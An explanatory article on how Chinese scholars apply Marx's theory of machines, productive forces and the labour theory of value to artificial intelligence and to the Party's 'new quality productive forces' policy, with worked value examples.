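# Marxist philosophy of technology in Chinese debates about AI

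## What did Marx say about machines, and who applies it to AI in China?

Marxist philosophy of technology is the study of how machines affect work, wealth and power, starting from what Karl Marx (1818–1883) wrote about the factories of his time. In most countries it is a specialist subject among left-wing academics. In China, Marxism is the doctrine of the ruling Communist Party and a standard part of university teaching, so many theorists write about artificial intelligence (AI) in terms Marx developed for steam engines and spinning machines. They rely on a few concepts and two texts, one that Marx published and one from his notebooks.

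### The concepts, in a cotton mill

A society's *productive forces* are its workers with their skills, the tools they use and the materials they work on, which together make up its power to produce. In a Manchester spinning mill around 1860, they were the spinners who knew how to mend a broken thread, the machines and the steam engine that drove them, and the bales of raw cotton. This list follows *Capital Volume One*, where Marx divides any work process into the work itself, the thing worked on and the instruments.

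Zhang and Fu, in *Triple Perspectives on Marx and Engels' Concept of Productive Forces*, concede that Marx and his collaborator Friedrich Engels never gave "productive forces" a single meaning. Sometimes the term means output per hour, and in an early manuscript it extends to the way people cooperate. Marx also counted science as a productive force, which makes it easy to count software as one too. Zhang and Fu treat "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for productivity growth led by advanced technology, as a development of the same idea.

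*Relations of production* are who owns the machines and materials, who directs the work and who keeps the product. In a Manchester cotton mill, the capitalist owns the machines and the cotton, hires and directs the spinners, and keeps the yarn. A *mode of production* is a type of economy, such as capitalism, that combines productive forces with relations of production. Distinguishing the forces from the relations lets us ask what would change if the workers or a socialist state took over the mill but kept every machine. Much Chinese writing about AI depends on this thought experiment.

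*Historical materialism* is Marx's theory that the way a society produces shapes its politics, law and ideas. In *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), Marx argued that productive forces grow until the existing relations of production, which once helped them grow, hold them back, and a period of revolution follows. He added that no social order perishes before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for. A socialist government in a poor country can easily read this as a reason to build industry first. *Dialectical materialism* is the wider official philosophy of nature and mind, which holds that matter comes first and that thought is a product of matter and of social practice.

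Marx illustrates *dead labour* and *living labour* with the spinning of ten pounds of yarn. The cotton costs ten shillings and the wear on the spindle two. Those twelve shillings stand for two days of work that other people have already done to grow the cotton and make the spindle. Such past work, stored in machines and materials, is dead labour. The spinner's work today is living labour, and without it the iron rusts and the cotton goes to waste. On this theory, the value of a good depends on the working time that society needs to produce it, which is why Marxists find it hard to say whether an AI system could create value.

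*Practice* is purposeful, social activity that changes the world. Marx wrote that a bee builds better cells than many architects build houses, but that even the worst architect has the building in mind before starting. Likewise, a weaver who sets up a loom for a chosen pattern is engaged in practice, but the loom is not. Chinese Marxists treat practice as what distinguishes humans. A *subject*, as opposed to a tool, is a being that acts from its own purposes and can bear responsibility.

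When the weaver's effort ends up fixed in cloth, or an engineer's knowledge in a loom, that is *objectification*. All production involves it and there is nothing wrong with it. *Alienation* is the condition in which what people make, or their own activity, confronts them as a power over them. Marx, in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, described four forms, and a spinner in the mill could suffer all of them:

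- Alienation from the product. The yarn belongs to the owner, who turns the proceeds into more machinery, so the harder she works the stronger the thing that rules her.
- Alienation from the activity. She works because she has to, and feels like herself only when the shift is over.
- Alienation from human nature, or "species-being". Free, conscious activity is what sets people apart from animals, and the mill reduces it to a way of staying alive.
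- Alienation from other people. She meets them in the roles the mill hands out, above all the owner as her master.

Marx then asked who this alien power could be. He considered the gods and nature and ruled both out: only another human being can hold such power over a person. It did not occur to him to consider the machine. Taken strictly, then, the 1844 account leaves room for AI as an instrument of somebody's domination and none for AI as the dominator. (The word "alienation" itself became politically dangerous in China during a controversy of the 1980s.)

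### The published text: a machine and its capitalist use

Marx's main published statement on machines is a long chapter of *Capital Volume One* (1867). In it, he divides developed machinery into a motor, a transmission and a working tool, and argues that the industrial revolution began with the tool. Few hand spinners could manage two threads at once, while the first spinning jenny ran twelve to eighteen spindles. Once a mechanism holds the tool, it hardly matters whether muscle, water or steam drives the machine.

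In what Marx calls the capitalist application of machinery, employers use machines to get more unpaid work from workers, not to spare them effort. A worker spends part of the day producing the equivalent of her own wages and the rest producing *surplus value*, which the employer keeps. By making goods cheaper, machinery shortens the part of the day that covers her wages and lengthens the part she works for nothing.

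The passage that writers on AI quote is Marx's description of the factory floor. He says that the craftsman used a tool, but in the factory the machine uses the worker, who has to follow its movements and becomes its living appendage. The worker's skill passes into the machine, which Marx calls dead labour and describes as dominating living labour and pumping it dry.

Marx discusses two descriptions of the automatic factory by Andrew Ure, an admirer of the factory system. In the first, the workers are the subject and tend a system of machines. In the second, a vast automaton is the subject and the workers are its conscious organs. Marx answered that the first description fits any large-scale use of machinery, while the second fits its use by capital. So when a machine appears to be in charge, he attributes that appearance to ownership.

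Marx made the same distinction in his history of machine-breaking. In the seventeenth century, workers across much of Europe revolted against the ribbon loom, and in Leiden their riots led the town council to ban it. In the early nineteenth century, English workers destroyed machinery on a large scale, mainly because of the power loom. Marx wrote that workers needed time and experience to learn to attack the way employers used machines rather than the machines themselves. He argued that machinery, which in itself shortens and lightens work, makes it longer and harder when capitalists use it.

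Marx drew that contrast while mocking economists who used it to explain away the harm. He agreed that machinery "as such" does not rob anyone of a living, but they reasoned that if machines as such do no harm, there is nothing to discuss. He compared them to Dickens's murderer Bill Sikes blaming the knife for the cut throat and warning the jury that civilisation cannot do without knives. Marx used the distinction to locate the cause of an injury, not to show that any particular machine is harmless.

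Marx also gave reasons to doubt that the harm machines do always comes from how their owners use them. He said one could write a whole history of inventions made since 1830 solely to arm employers against strikes, and he put the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, first among them. James Nasmyth, who invented the steam hammer, testified that the self-acting tools he introduced after the engineers' strikes of 1851 let him cut his workforce of adult men from 1,500 to 750. If someone designs a machine to make skilled workers dispensable, part of the harm comes from the design, and a change of owner will not automatically remove it, though Marx did not develop this point.

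### The notebook pages: the "general intellect"

The other text comes from the *Grundrisse*, notebooks that Marx wrote in 1857 and 1858 and never published. It is usually called the "Fragment on Machines", though Marx did not give it that title. Readers have used the title only since the early 1960s, according to *General Intellect*, an article in the journal *Krisis*.

In *The Fragment on Machines*, much of which anticipates *Capital*, Marx describes a machine that has taken over the worker's skill and is "itself the virtuoso". Science, he writes, does not exist in the worker's own head but acts on the worker through the machine as an alien power. He also argues that machinery would still be useful if it stopped being capital, just as gold would still be useful if it stopped being money, so its usefulness does not prove that capitalism is the best setting for it.

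The pages stand out for the future they describe. As industry advances, output depends less on hours worked and more on the state of science and technology. The worker "steps to the side" of production and becomes its watchman and regulator. This puts capital in a contradiction, because it keeps reducing labour time but still uses labour time as the only measure of wealth. Marx expected the contradiction to make production for exchange break down. He thought that if the workers took control of their own surplus labour, free time would become the measure of wealth. He quoted with approval an 1821 pamphlet that calls a nation truly rich when people work six hours a day instead of twelve. But in the same pages he dismissed as absurd the idea that machinery creates value independently of labour time.

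In a widely cited passage, Marx then calls locomotives, telegraphs and self-acting mules "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand". He writes that the growth of such equipment indicates how far general social knowledge has become a direct force of production, and how far social life has come under the control of the *general intellect*. The passage has an obvious appeal for writers on AI, because a language model, which engineers train on huge amounts of other people's text, looks very much like social knowledge turned into a machine.

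Marx uses the phrase "general intellect" only in these pages, as Martin Spence points out in *Marx against Marx*, and their main subject is fixed capital, meaning the plant and machinery that a business keeps using. Matteo Pasquinelli, in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, notes that Marx wrote the phrase in English and was echoing British campaigns of the 1820s for popular education. Theories built on the phrase therefore come mostly from later writers rather than from Marx, though this doesn't show that the idea is wrong for AI.

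Chen, for example, calls AI the contemporary objectified form of the general intellect in *Artificial Intelligence and the Realization of General Intelligence*. Chen correctly says that Marx was studying machinery as capital, not machinery in itself, and so objects to other scholars who read the Fragment as pure philosophy of technology. But Chen also argues that the general intellect is in some sense alive and active, and does not belong to humans alone. Marx's phrase "self-activating objectified labour" gives this claim some support, but his sentence about organs of the human brain counts against it. On balance, the claim reads more like Chen's own philosophy than Marx's.

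### Soviet textbooks and the "dialectics of nature"

A Soviet interpretation stands between Marx and today's Chinese authors. In *From Industrial Machines to Interpretive Machines*, Zhu and Gao describe how Soviet scholars of the 1930s condensed Marx into textbook principles. Their account of machines relied on Marx's early remark that the hand-mill gives you feudal society and the steam-mill industrial capitalism, and on his distinction in *Capital* between machinery and its capitalist application. They concluded that technology determines the relations of production, and that a machine is a neutral means whose bad effects come from capitalism. On this view, socialism should change the social system and keep the equipment. In that spirit, Soviet industry even adopted Taylorism, the American method of breaking factory work into closely timed and supervised steps.

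Western Marxists such as the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács and the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists, held instead that machinery carries social values and can itself be a form of domination. Zhu and Gao report that the American historian David Noble later argued that industry favoured numerically controlled machine tools partly because they weakened skilled machinists' control over production. Noble's example closely resembles Marx's example of the self-acting mule. The textbook reading has support in Marx, but it keeps only the part of the chapter that suits a government trying to industrialise quickly.

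China learned much of its Marxism from Soviet textbooks. For his essays on practice and contradiction, Mao Zedong drew on one that was published in Chinese between 1936 and 1938. A Chinese replacement appeared only in 1961, after relations with Moscow had soured. A generation of Chinese students therefore probably took the view that machines are neutral to be Marx's own.

The academic study of technology grew out of a different branch, the *dialectics of nature*, named after an unfinished manuscript in which Engels tried to show that the natural sciences obey the same general laws of development as society. Liu (2026), in *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China*, dates its start in China to 1956, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a research group on the subject and a journal followed. The philosophy of technology proper began with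 two short papers in 1957, one by Qian Xuesen, the founder of engineering cybernetics, and the other by the philosopher Chen Changshu. Both dealt with the methods engineers use, not with factory owners or exploitation.

A newspaper article about a machine tool brought the field to prominence. Three scholars at the Harbin Institute of Technology published it in November 1960, describing the "internal contradictions" of a lathe-like machine that engineers could assemble from standard blocks. Mao took a strong interest, and the three scholars wrote a sequel in 1961 at his written request. *Red Flag*, then the Party's theoretical journal, had reprinted the first article in 1960. Liu writes that Chinese scholars took up the dialectics of production and technology enthusiastically from then on. The article is an odd founding text by Western standards because the contradictions it describes are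 inside the machine, not between the machine and the people who work it.

After Mao's death in 1976, the subject became an ordinary discipline. Philosophers were discussing whether machines can think as early as 1978. Chen Changshu defined the subject in 1983 as the study of the general laws of transforming nature, and the first national conference met in Chengdu in November 1985. A "Northeast school" formed around three universities of technology in Shenyang, Harbin and Dalian, with innovation as its central theme. After 2001, attention shifted to foreign authors. Liu sees a clear return to Marx in recent years, with scholars rereading *Capital* and the Fragment to criticise digital capitalism.

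Other accounts give engineers and philosophers a smaller role than Liu's does. Gao (2016), in *From dialectics of nature to STS*, says the dialectics of nature influenced state science policy, including on dams and nuclear weapons, then gradually declined as Western science studies arrived. Zhang Yunfei, a professor at Renmin University's School of Marxism, in *中国共产党开创自然辩证法事业的历程和成就* (a history of the Party's work in the field), presents the dialectics of nature as a cause that the Party founded and an original Party contribution to Marxism.

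University courses still use the old name. At the East China University of Science and Technology, the outline for *《自然辨证法概论》*, an introduction to the dialectics of nature, specifies eighteen hours of teaching, mainly for master's students in science and engineering, with a national textbook. Many people who build AI systems in China have presumably taken a similar course.

### Who writes, and with what authority

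Most of the authors work in schools of Marxism, the university departments that teach the compulsory courses in political theory. Liu works in one at Qufu Normal University. Like academics everywhere, these scholars need publications, and editors want papers on AI. A paper from such a school gets its authority from its argument and the journal that accepted it.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is the state's main research body for the social sciences and humanities. It answers to the central government, and its staff both publish research and advise officials. Its Marxism institute runs *Studies on Marxism*, a leading journal in the field. An article there shows that official theorists consider a position respectable, which an article in a provincial university journal can't show. It doesn't show that anyone in power has adopted the position.

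The Journal of Dialectics of Nature is closer to an ordinary scholarly periodical. Its editors describe it as covering the philosophy, history and sociology of science and technology, and its contributors include philosophers of science with no special commitment to Marx. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the natural-science counterpart of the social science academy, launched it in 1979 in response to the policy of opening to the outside world, according to *Chinese Studies in the History and Philosophy of Science and Technology* (1996), an anthology of its early articles.

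*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the theoretical journal of the Party's Central Committee and replaced *Red Flag* in 1988. It regularly publishes speeches by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, which are authoritative because he gave them. Unsigned editorials are the next most authoritative. A professor's signed essay has passed politically careful editors, so it shows what the Party is content to publish, but it remains the professor's own work. *Red Flag Manuscripts*, from the same publishing house, carries more essays by academics and is often more combative, but it has less weight than *Qiushi*.

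These academic papers are not Party policy, which comes from Central Committee decisions, leaders' speeches, laws and ministry regulations. Readers can confuse the two because scholars often open with a leader's words. Chen's article on the general intellect begins with Xi's instructions to a Politburo study session on AI. This opening connects the topic to the Party's agenda but doesn't show whether Xi has a view on the general intellect. State funding doesn't show that a paper is Party policy either. The National Social Science Fund paid for Liu's history under a project on designing AI around human values, but the fund supports scholars who disagree with one another.

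Authors with state posts and state grants seldom contradict a formula that the leadership has settled, so it is a mistake to treat their papers as free expressions of opinion. When they all repeat a formula, that is poor evidence of what they think. Their disagreements with each other are usually more informative.

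## Why is AI called a productive force, and what does "new quality productive forces" add?

The set phrase most relevant to writers on AI is "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力). Xi Jinping introduced it in September 2023 while touring Heilongjiang, a province in China's far north-east. The Vietnamese philosopher Nguyen (2025) reports in *Theory of new quality productive forces in China* that Chinese scholars had published about 8,000 academic articles on it by May 2025.

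### From Marx's manuscripts to Heilongjiang

In manuscripts of 1861–1863, Marx listed three main ways to make labour more productive: cooperation, the division of labour, and the use of machinery or the power of science. He counted science among the productive forces, but Zhang and Fu take him to mean that it is only a potential productive force until somebody builds it into a machine. A theorem published in a journal, for example, becomes productive only when it is used in something like a kiln's control system. AI easily meets the condition of being built into machines.

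In China, the productive forces became the standard for judging government. Mao said that the purpose of socialist revolution was to liberate them. Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao, called developing them the fundamental task of socialism, and in 1988 he called science and technology the "primary productive force". Marx had already counted science among the productive forces. Deng ranked it first, which was useful in a country that had persecuted its scientists during the Cultural Revolution. Authors now treat Deng's statement as an axiom. Zhang Jianyun opens *The Core and Characteristics of the New Round of Technological Revolution* with it and offers no argument for it. Liu Dian of Fudan University presents Xi's phrase "new quality productive forces" as a deepening of Deng's, according to a summary in China Policy's *the theoretical value of new productive forces*.

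The word "quality" has much less basis in Marx's writings, and little for a national strategy to rest on. Zhang and Fu trace it to a note in one of Marx's draft plans, "Growth of productive forces, quantity and quality", and concede that no surviving text develops the idea. They also cite a remark in *The German Ideology* that a new productive force changes the division of labour unless it merely adds more of the same, as when farmers plough new land.

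The term "new quality productive forces" was introduced when it was more because of economic conditions than Marxist theory. Nguyen points out that heavy investment was bringing diminishing returns in growth, the population was ageing, and the United States and its allies had restricted Chinese firms' access to technology. An essay on the Marxism Research Network site, which translates Chinese Marxist scholarship, likewise presents the new forces as the way to stop foreigners "strangling" China over core technologies.

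### The official definition

Xi defined the term at a Politburo study session on 31 January 2024. The official report, translated in CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Accelerating the Development of New Qualitative Productive Forces* (2024), has four main parts:

- New quality productive forces are advanced productive forces in which innovation leads. They break with the old path of growth, have high technology, efficiency and quality, and fit the Party's "new development philosophy" of innovation, coordination, green growth, openness and sharing.
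- They come from technological breakthroughs, new ways of allocating the factors of production, and the upgrading of industry.
- They consist of a leap in workers, in the instruments of labour and in the objects of labour, and a better combination of the three.
- Their "core sign" is a large rise in total factor productivity.

Only the third part is distinctively Marxist. The fourth comes from mainstream economics. Total factor productivity is what remains of growth after economists subtract the contributions of extra capital and extra labour:

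growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − α × growth in capital − (1 − α) × growth in labour

Here α is capital's share of national income. If α is one half, output grows by 5%, the capital stock grows by 6%, and the workforce stays the same size, then capital accounts for three percentage points of growth and total factor productivity for the other two. The calculation treats capital as contributing to output in its own right and usually assumes that markets pay each factor what it contributes, which is close to the kind of economics Marx wrote *Capital* to attack. Total factor productivity is also a residual, so better software raises it, but so does anything else the statisticians failed to measure.

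The definition doesn't mention ownership, so it applies equally to a robot owned by the state, a private company or the workers who tend it.

### Worker, tool and material

Theorists fit AI into this scheme one element at a time. On workers, Qiushi's *Understanding New Quality Productive Forces and Accelerating Their Development* (2024) says the people best suited to the new forces are strategic experts and staff who can run the new equipment, not "ordinary workers who engage in simple repetitive labor." Lan's *Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* adds that AI turns a division of labour between people into one between people and machines.

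The Xi Jinping Economic Thought Research Center, in *Connotations, Characteristics, and Development Priorities of New Quality Productive Forces*, counts industrial software among the "non-physical production tools", so tools no longer have to be physical objects. Dong, a vice president of Peking University, calls AI a general-purpose technology that can serve as a tool in almost any economic activity in the *People's Daily* article *"AI Plus" Empowers the Development of New Quality Productive Forces*. Dong gives the example of clothing factories where AI models help with design and link cutting, sewing, ironing and warehousing, so that made-to-order clothes become a larger share of output.

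The new material is data, which Qiushi's commentators class as an object of labour that is intangible and not limited by time or space. Spinning uses up cotton, but a company can train a second model on the same text, and some of the scholars Nguyen reviews maintain that data gains value as it circulates. Data also changes category. A developer turns text into a model, uses the model as a tool, and may then train the next model on its output. Marx's categories allow for this, because he held that whether a thing is a material, a tool or a product depends on its function in the work.

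A tool that acts is harder to fit into the Marxist concept of productive forces. The economist Liu Zhibiao, in *New Production Relations Driven by New Quality Productive Forces* (2024), argues that earlier computers only assisted mental work by following instructions, while AI can make decisions and replace some of that work. Liu puts intelligent machines at the core of the productive forces and even credits them with "independent consciousness". From this, Liu derives four kinds of production relation: between people, between people and machines, between people through machines, and between machines.

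This goes well beyond what most writers on the subject accept. Lan calls AI "simulated intelligence", a computing system that cannot understand needs and that people are fully capable of leading. Yu and Wang, in *Three Interpretations of the Marxist Concept of Productive Forces*, hold that the worker is the only "subjective factor" in production and that things become productive only through people. By their principle, Liu Zhibiao has made a category mistake. When two firms' scheduling agents negotiate a delivery slot, the agents are tools, and the relation of production is between the firms. That seems the better reading of Marx, though it classifies the agents without helping a manager predict what they will do.

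Liu Zhibiao's account also has a gap. Liu argues that there can be no fundamental conflict between robots and people because robots want neither wages nor esteem. Yet in the same paper, Liu predicts that most low- and middle-skilled workers will be subordinate to machines. A Marxist would want to know who gains from that arrangement.

### Relations of production, and the reforms they justify

The doctrine also covers relations of production. Xi told the Politburo that these must suit the productive forces, and that China therefore needs "new type" relations of production. He called for a high-standard market system, an easier flow of resources to advanced industries, further opening to foreign business, and an income system that rewards knowledge, technology, management, capital and data as well as labour. Readers of Marx would instead expect a discussion of ownership.

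The economist Chen Binkai, quoted in China Policy's *what are new productive forces?*, explains all of Deng's "reform and opening" as a resetting of the relations of production, and expects "new quality productive forces" to mean another round of it. Liu Zhibiao proposes the most specific reforms. Liu wants key technical staff to be able to hold a majority of the shares in technology firms, companies to be able to write off the cost of retraining people as they write off machinery, and officials to stop favouring manufacturing over services. Liu also argues that household incomes have to rise, because machines with unlimited capacity will otherwise produce more than people can buy.

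Liu Zhibiao also disputes the idea that AI makes central planning workable because a planner with enough data could, in theory, forecast demand and avoid the waste of competition. Liu's first objection is that much of what firms and customers know is tacit, so nobody can record it and feed it to a machine. The second is that planners would rely on data that comes from markets, so abolishing markets would eliminate the data they need. The second objection is stronger because AI systems already learn a good deal of tacit skill from examples, but they can't get price data from trades that never happen.

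Others draw more statist conclusions from the same premise. The Xi Jinping Economic Thought Research Center wants the state to organise major technological breakthroughs. Zhang and Fu want state-owned enterprises to grow larger and stronger, and propose "green lights" and "red lights" for private capital. All of them accept that relations of production must suit productive forces, but an official cannot work out from that principle alone which changes to make.

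The doctrine is most useful on data. Unlike cotton, which had a clear owner, a hospital's scans or a platform's records of its drivers have several possible owners, and AI developers can't buy data that nobody has a clear right to sell. Dong wants the state to define property rights in data, separate the different kinds of right and protect what data processors earn. In this case a new object of labour does require new rules about ownership, much as Marx's theory would lead one to expect.

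### "AI Plus" and the Five-Year Plan

The theory reached AI policy through "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI across the economy. The leadership's annual economic conference made the programme a priority in December 2024, and the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued detailed instructions the following August. The instructions open with the aim of driving "revolutionary leaps" in productive forces and "profound transformations in the relations of production". The measures are more ordinary: shared computing power, open-source models, support for synthetic data, payment for those who supply data, and checks on how AI will affect jobs. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a follow-up for industry translated by CSET, includes selecting 1,000 benchmark companies.

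The National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, according to the state news agency Xinhua. In the translation EUCLERA published as *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a core principle is to adapt the relations of production to the productive forces and "the superstructure to the economic base". The superstructure means politics, law and ideas. The plan also commits China to "actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

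| Source | Measure | Latest figure given | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council | Uptake of new smart devices and AI agents | None | Over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 |
| EUCLERA | Annual growth in research and development spending | 9.1% (2025) | Over 7% |
| EUCLERA | Core digital industries as a share of GDP | 10.5% (2024) | 12.5% by 2030 |
| EUCLERA | High-value invention patents per 10,000 people | 16 (2025) | Over 22 by 2030 |
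| EUCLERA | Annual growth in labour productivity | 6.1% (2025) | Faster than GDP |
| EUCLERA | Total factor productivity | None | To "rise steadily" |

The plan sets no target for total factor productivity (the last row), although Xi made it the core sign of the new forces. The planners may have been prudent, since total factor productivity is estimated as a residual and the estimates vary with the method. But without a target, nobody will be able to say in 2030 whether the new forces developed on schedule. The plan classes all the numerical targets for innovation as "anticipatory", while those for schooling, pollution, grain and energy are mostly binding.

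The 70% target is less demanding than it looks. The State Council gave no formula for it and grouped devices with agents. Its list of new smart devices includes AI-equipped phones, computers and cars, so ordinary phone upgrades could meet much of the target without changing how anyone produces anything. Grouping agents with phones also suggests that officials regard agents as equipment, as Lan does, and not as new parties to production, as Liu Zhibiao does.

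### Is this technological determinism?

Official writing is open to the charge of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Qiushi's commentators expect the new forces to "inevitably" bring revolutionary changes in the relations of production. Nguyen quotes one group of scholars who say that farming gave rise to the centralised authoritarian state, machine industry to bureaucracy under the rule of law, and information technology to "polycentric governance".

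Yu and Wang give the fullest Chinese reply, though they direct it at Western authors. They point out that Marx counted people, instruments and materials as the elements of production, while Stalin dropped materials. Nikolai Bukharin, another Soviet leader, treated the productive forces as a technical category. Western scholars such as the philosophers William Shaw and Jürgen Habermas then reduced everything to technology. Yu and Wang counter with Marx's statement that gains in productive power come from the social character of labour, the division of labour and intellectual work, especially natural science. A machine therefore raises output only where people have organised work to use it.

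This is a sound reading of Marx. Yu and Wang's further complaint that determinism serves as a defence of capitalism is irrelevant, because a theory can suit capitalists and be true. It is also unfair to Habermas, who criticised faith in technology as a way of legitimising the capitalist state. They object to his statement that technology and science have become the "primary productive force", but do not mention Deng, who also used these words.

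Lan instead argues that technology should be measured on two scales, a "material scale" of what it can produce and a "scale of human relations" that covers who controls it and whether people develop freely. The second scale draws on Marx's distinction between a machine and its capitalist use. Lan therefore rejects both the belief that technology will solve everything and the wish to return to a time before it. Lan's approach avoids determinism about technology's effects but not about its development, since Lan still regards the progression from hand tools to automatic machinery as inevitable.

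The best evidence against the charge of determinism is that the government makes Five-Year Plans, which a consistent determinist would have little use for. Liu Dian describes "new quality productive forces" as embodying the Party's view that it guides the development of the productive forces. But this view is hard to reconcile with historical materialism. The state belongs to the superstructure, which is supposed to rest on the economy, yet in China the state is designing the economy. Qiushi's commentators allow for some influence in that direction when they write that the relations of production react back on the productive forces, but they do not explain how much influence the theory can allow and still be materialist.

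### Should the Party fear its own theory?

If new productive forces overturn old political orders, a party that has ruled since 1949 might hesitate to encourage them. *Xi Jinping and the Unsettling Logic of Marxist History*, an essay in India's World, raises this objection. It says Party theorists try to avoid the problem by arguing that the Party directs history and so is not subject to it, that China's political system has already adapted, or that "relations of production" means arrangements inside firms, which ordinary reforms can fix.

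The essay counts laws and political institutions among the relations of production, whereas Marx placed them in the superstructure, which changes as a consequence of changes in those relations. The objection still holds after this correction, as Zhang and Fu's argument shows. They quote Marx and Engels's claim that revolution is "the only possible way out" of a conflict between the forces and relations of production, and list it among the ideas that offer insights for developing new quality productive forces. But they leave revolution out of their practical lessons, writing instead that reform can resolve the conflict "within the same social formation".

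Zhang and Fu could have argued that the Party is safe because China's relations of production are socialist. Marx called capitalist relations of production the last antagonistic form, and Mao argued in 1957 that forces and relations of production still conflict under socialism but that the system can resolve the conflict itself. Whether China's relations of production are socialist, though, depends on who owns and controls the economy, which the theory of productive forces can't establish. Zhang and Fu also don't explain how to recognise when reform is no longer enough, so no amount of conflict would count against their position.

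Some of the scholars Nguyen quotes see the new technology as strengthening the Party. The Party could use big data and AI to monitor in real time how officials carry out policy, and online platforms to bring its theory to every member. They may well be right that the political order will stay in place, but Marx's scheme would lead us to expect new productive forces to change it.

### Does the term do more than "productivity"?

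Chinese uses one word, 生产力, for both "productive forces" and "productivity", and *Qiushi*'s translators switch between the two. In their English version of Xi's definition, new quality productive forces are, in essence, "advanced productivity". Yu and Wang insist that the concept must not be reduced to economic growth, because it also concerns human liberation, but the official core sign of these forces is a growth statistic.

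The term "new quality productive forces" adds little as an explanation. Nobody has said what kind of large rise in productivity would not count as "new quality", except one that fails the definition's other conditions. Those conditions are also hard to apply. Xi said that the new forces are in themselves green, so a data centre that runs on coal power must either count as green or fall outside the concept, however advanced its chips. Scholars have also extended the term to culture and elderly care, which makes it even harder to say what it excludes.

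The Marxist pairing of productive forces with relations of production is useful because it gets people into the habit of asking about institutions, such as who owns the training data or whether engineers should hold shares. A productivity figure doesn't prompt those questions. Economists with no interest in Marx also ask them, under the heading of property rights.

Breslin and Ren, who study the slogan's implications for European companies, conclude that the leadership also wants the term to signal a change in the basic nature of the economy and not just a new set of priorities. Officials and company managers have good reason to use the same language, whatever they think of the theory. In *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026), Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, reports that a professor in a leading Chinese economics department told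 him most colleagues "pay only lip service to Marxism". Varoufakis thinks AI is now boosting the minority who take Marx seriously, chiefly because of what automation might do to value.

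## Can AI create value on a Marxist account?

Most Chinese Marxists who write about this question say that AI cannot create value. They accept that it can produce more and cheaper goods and make its owners rich. But in Marx's theory only human work creates value, so an AI system can only pass on the value of the work that went into building it. A minority disagree. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "value", but Marx's account of exploitation depends on the answer, and *Studies on Marxism* keeps publishing on the question.

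### The labour theory of value

Marx separated a good's *use value*, meaning what it is good for, from its *value*, the amount of labour that society normally needs to produce it. A slow weaver doesn't make more valuable cloth. The rule is:

value of a commodity = value passed on from machines and materials + value added by living labour

If a loom took 1,000 hours of labour to build and weaves 10,000 bolts of cloth before it wears out, it passes on a tenth of an hour of labour to each bolt. A better loom makes more cloth, but it cannot pass on more labour than went into building it. Marx therefore called spending on machines and materials *constant capital*. He called spending on wages *variable capital*, because workers add surplus value beyond the value of their wages.

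In *Rethinking Marx's Labour Theory of Value under the Challenge of AI* (2025), Yu Tianyu, a professor of Marxism at Jilin University, explains the problem this rule faces when a factory has no workers. An employer starts with money, buys commodities and ends with more money. If everyone buys and sells at full value, the extra money can only come from what workers add during production. So in a factory without workers, either the extra money comes from overcharging customers, or the AI system creates surplus value itself. In the second case, the owner would be exploiting something that is already part of the owner's capital, which makes no sense. Yu thinks Marx can escape this dilemma.

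### Ten workers, then two

Suppose a workshop employs ten people for eight hours each, and their wages are worth half the value they add. It then installs an AI system that doubles output and needs only two people to run it. All the figures are in hours of labour except the units and the profit rate.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on by machines or the AI system | 40 | 60 |
| Added by workers | 80 | 16 |
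| Total value | 120 | 76 |
| Units produced | 120 | 240 |
| Value of one unit | 1 | about 0.32 |
| Wages | 40 | 8 |
| Surplus value | 40 | 8 |
| Profit rate (surplus ÷ machines and wages) | 40 ÷ 80 = 50% | 8 ÷ 68 = about 12% |

Customers do well, since there are twice as many goods at a third of the value. But the owner now gets 8 hours of unpaid work a day instead of 40, on an outlay that has hardly fallen. (The profit rate here counts only the capital that the workshop uses up in a day. Marx measured profit against everything the owner has invested, which would lower both rates.)

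Exploiting the two remaining workers more would not restore the profit rate to 50%. Even if they worked for nothing, the surplus would be 16 hours and the profit rate about 27%. The price of the AI system matters more. If the system passed on only 8 hours of value, the profit rate would return to 50%. Marx expected profit rates to fall in the long run, but he listed cheaper machinery among the forces that work against the fall. The example therefore shows a tendency, and we can't use it to predict what AI will do to profits.

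Zhao Min and Wang Jinqiu (2020) are bolder in *A Marxist Political-Economic Analysis of Intelligent Production under Capitalism*. They argue that intelligent machinery erodes the value capitalism depends on, so capital has to restrict production, which holds the technology back. They expect the technology to develop fully in China's socialist economy instead. Their claim is at least testable, and American companies' enormous spending on AI since 2020 counts against it.

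### Why firms automate anyway

On Marx's account, owners pay for automation even though it shrinks the surplus, because the first firm to automate gains at the expense of the average firm. Suppose the rest of the industry still needs an hour of labour per unit, so the going price is equivalent to one hour. The workshop can undercut everyone by selling its 240 units at 0.8 hours each. It takes in 192 hours, spends 68 and keeps 124, about three times what it made with ten workers.

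Its rivals then buy the same system. The normal labour requirement drops to 0.32 hours, the price falls with it, and every firm is left with a surplus of 8 hours. Each owner acted sensibly, but the industry as a whole is worse off. Marx added that once machines have spread through an industry, the surplus plainly comes from the workers who run them, not from the workers they replaced. Wang Shuixing (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Marx's Labour Theory of Value*, and Yu Tianyu both quote this passage to argue against the idea that AI creates value.

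The source of the temporary 124 hours is less clear. Marx said that exceptionally productive labour counts as intensified labour, so the two workers' 16 hours would count as 132. But Wang Shuixing also repeats Marx's rule that the same labour adds the same value in the same time, whether or not it uses AI. By that rule, the extra value must come from elsewhere, presumably from customers and slower firms.

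In *Transformation Logic between Individual Labor and Social Labor in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Li Songling (2024), an economist at Hunan University, welcomes the extra surplus value because it encourages capital to develop and use AI. Li also argues that labour and capital should both receive income according to their contribution. That fits current Chinese policy but seems to conflict with a theory in which capital contributes no new value. The usual response is to treat the creation of value and its distribution as separate questions.

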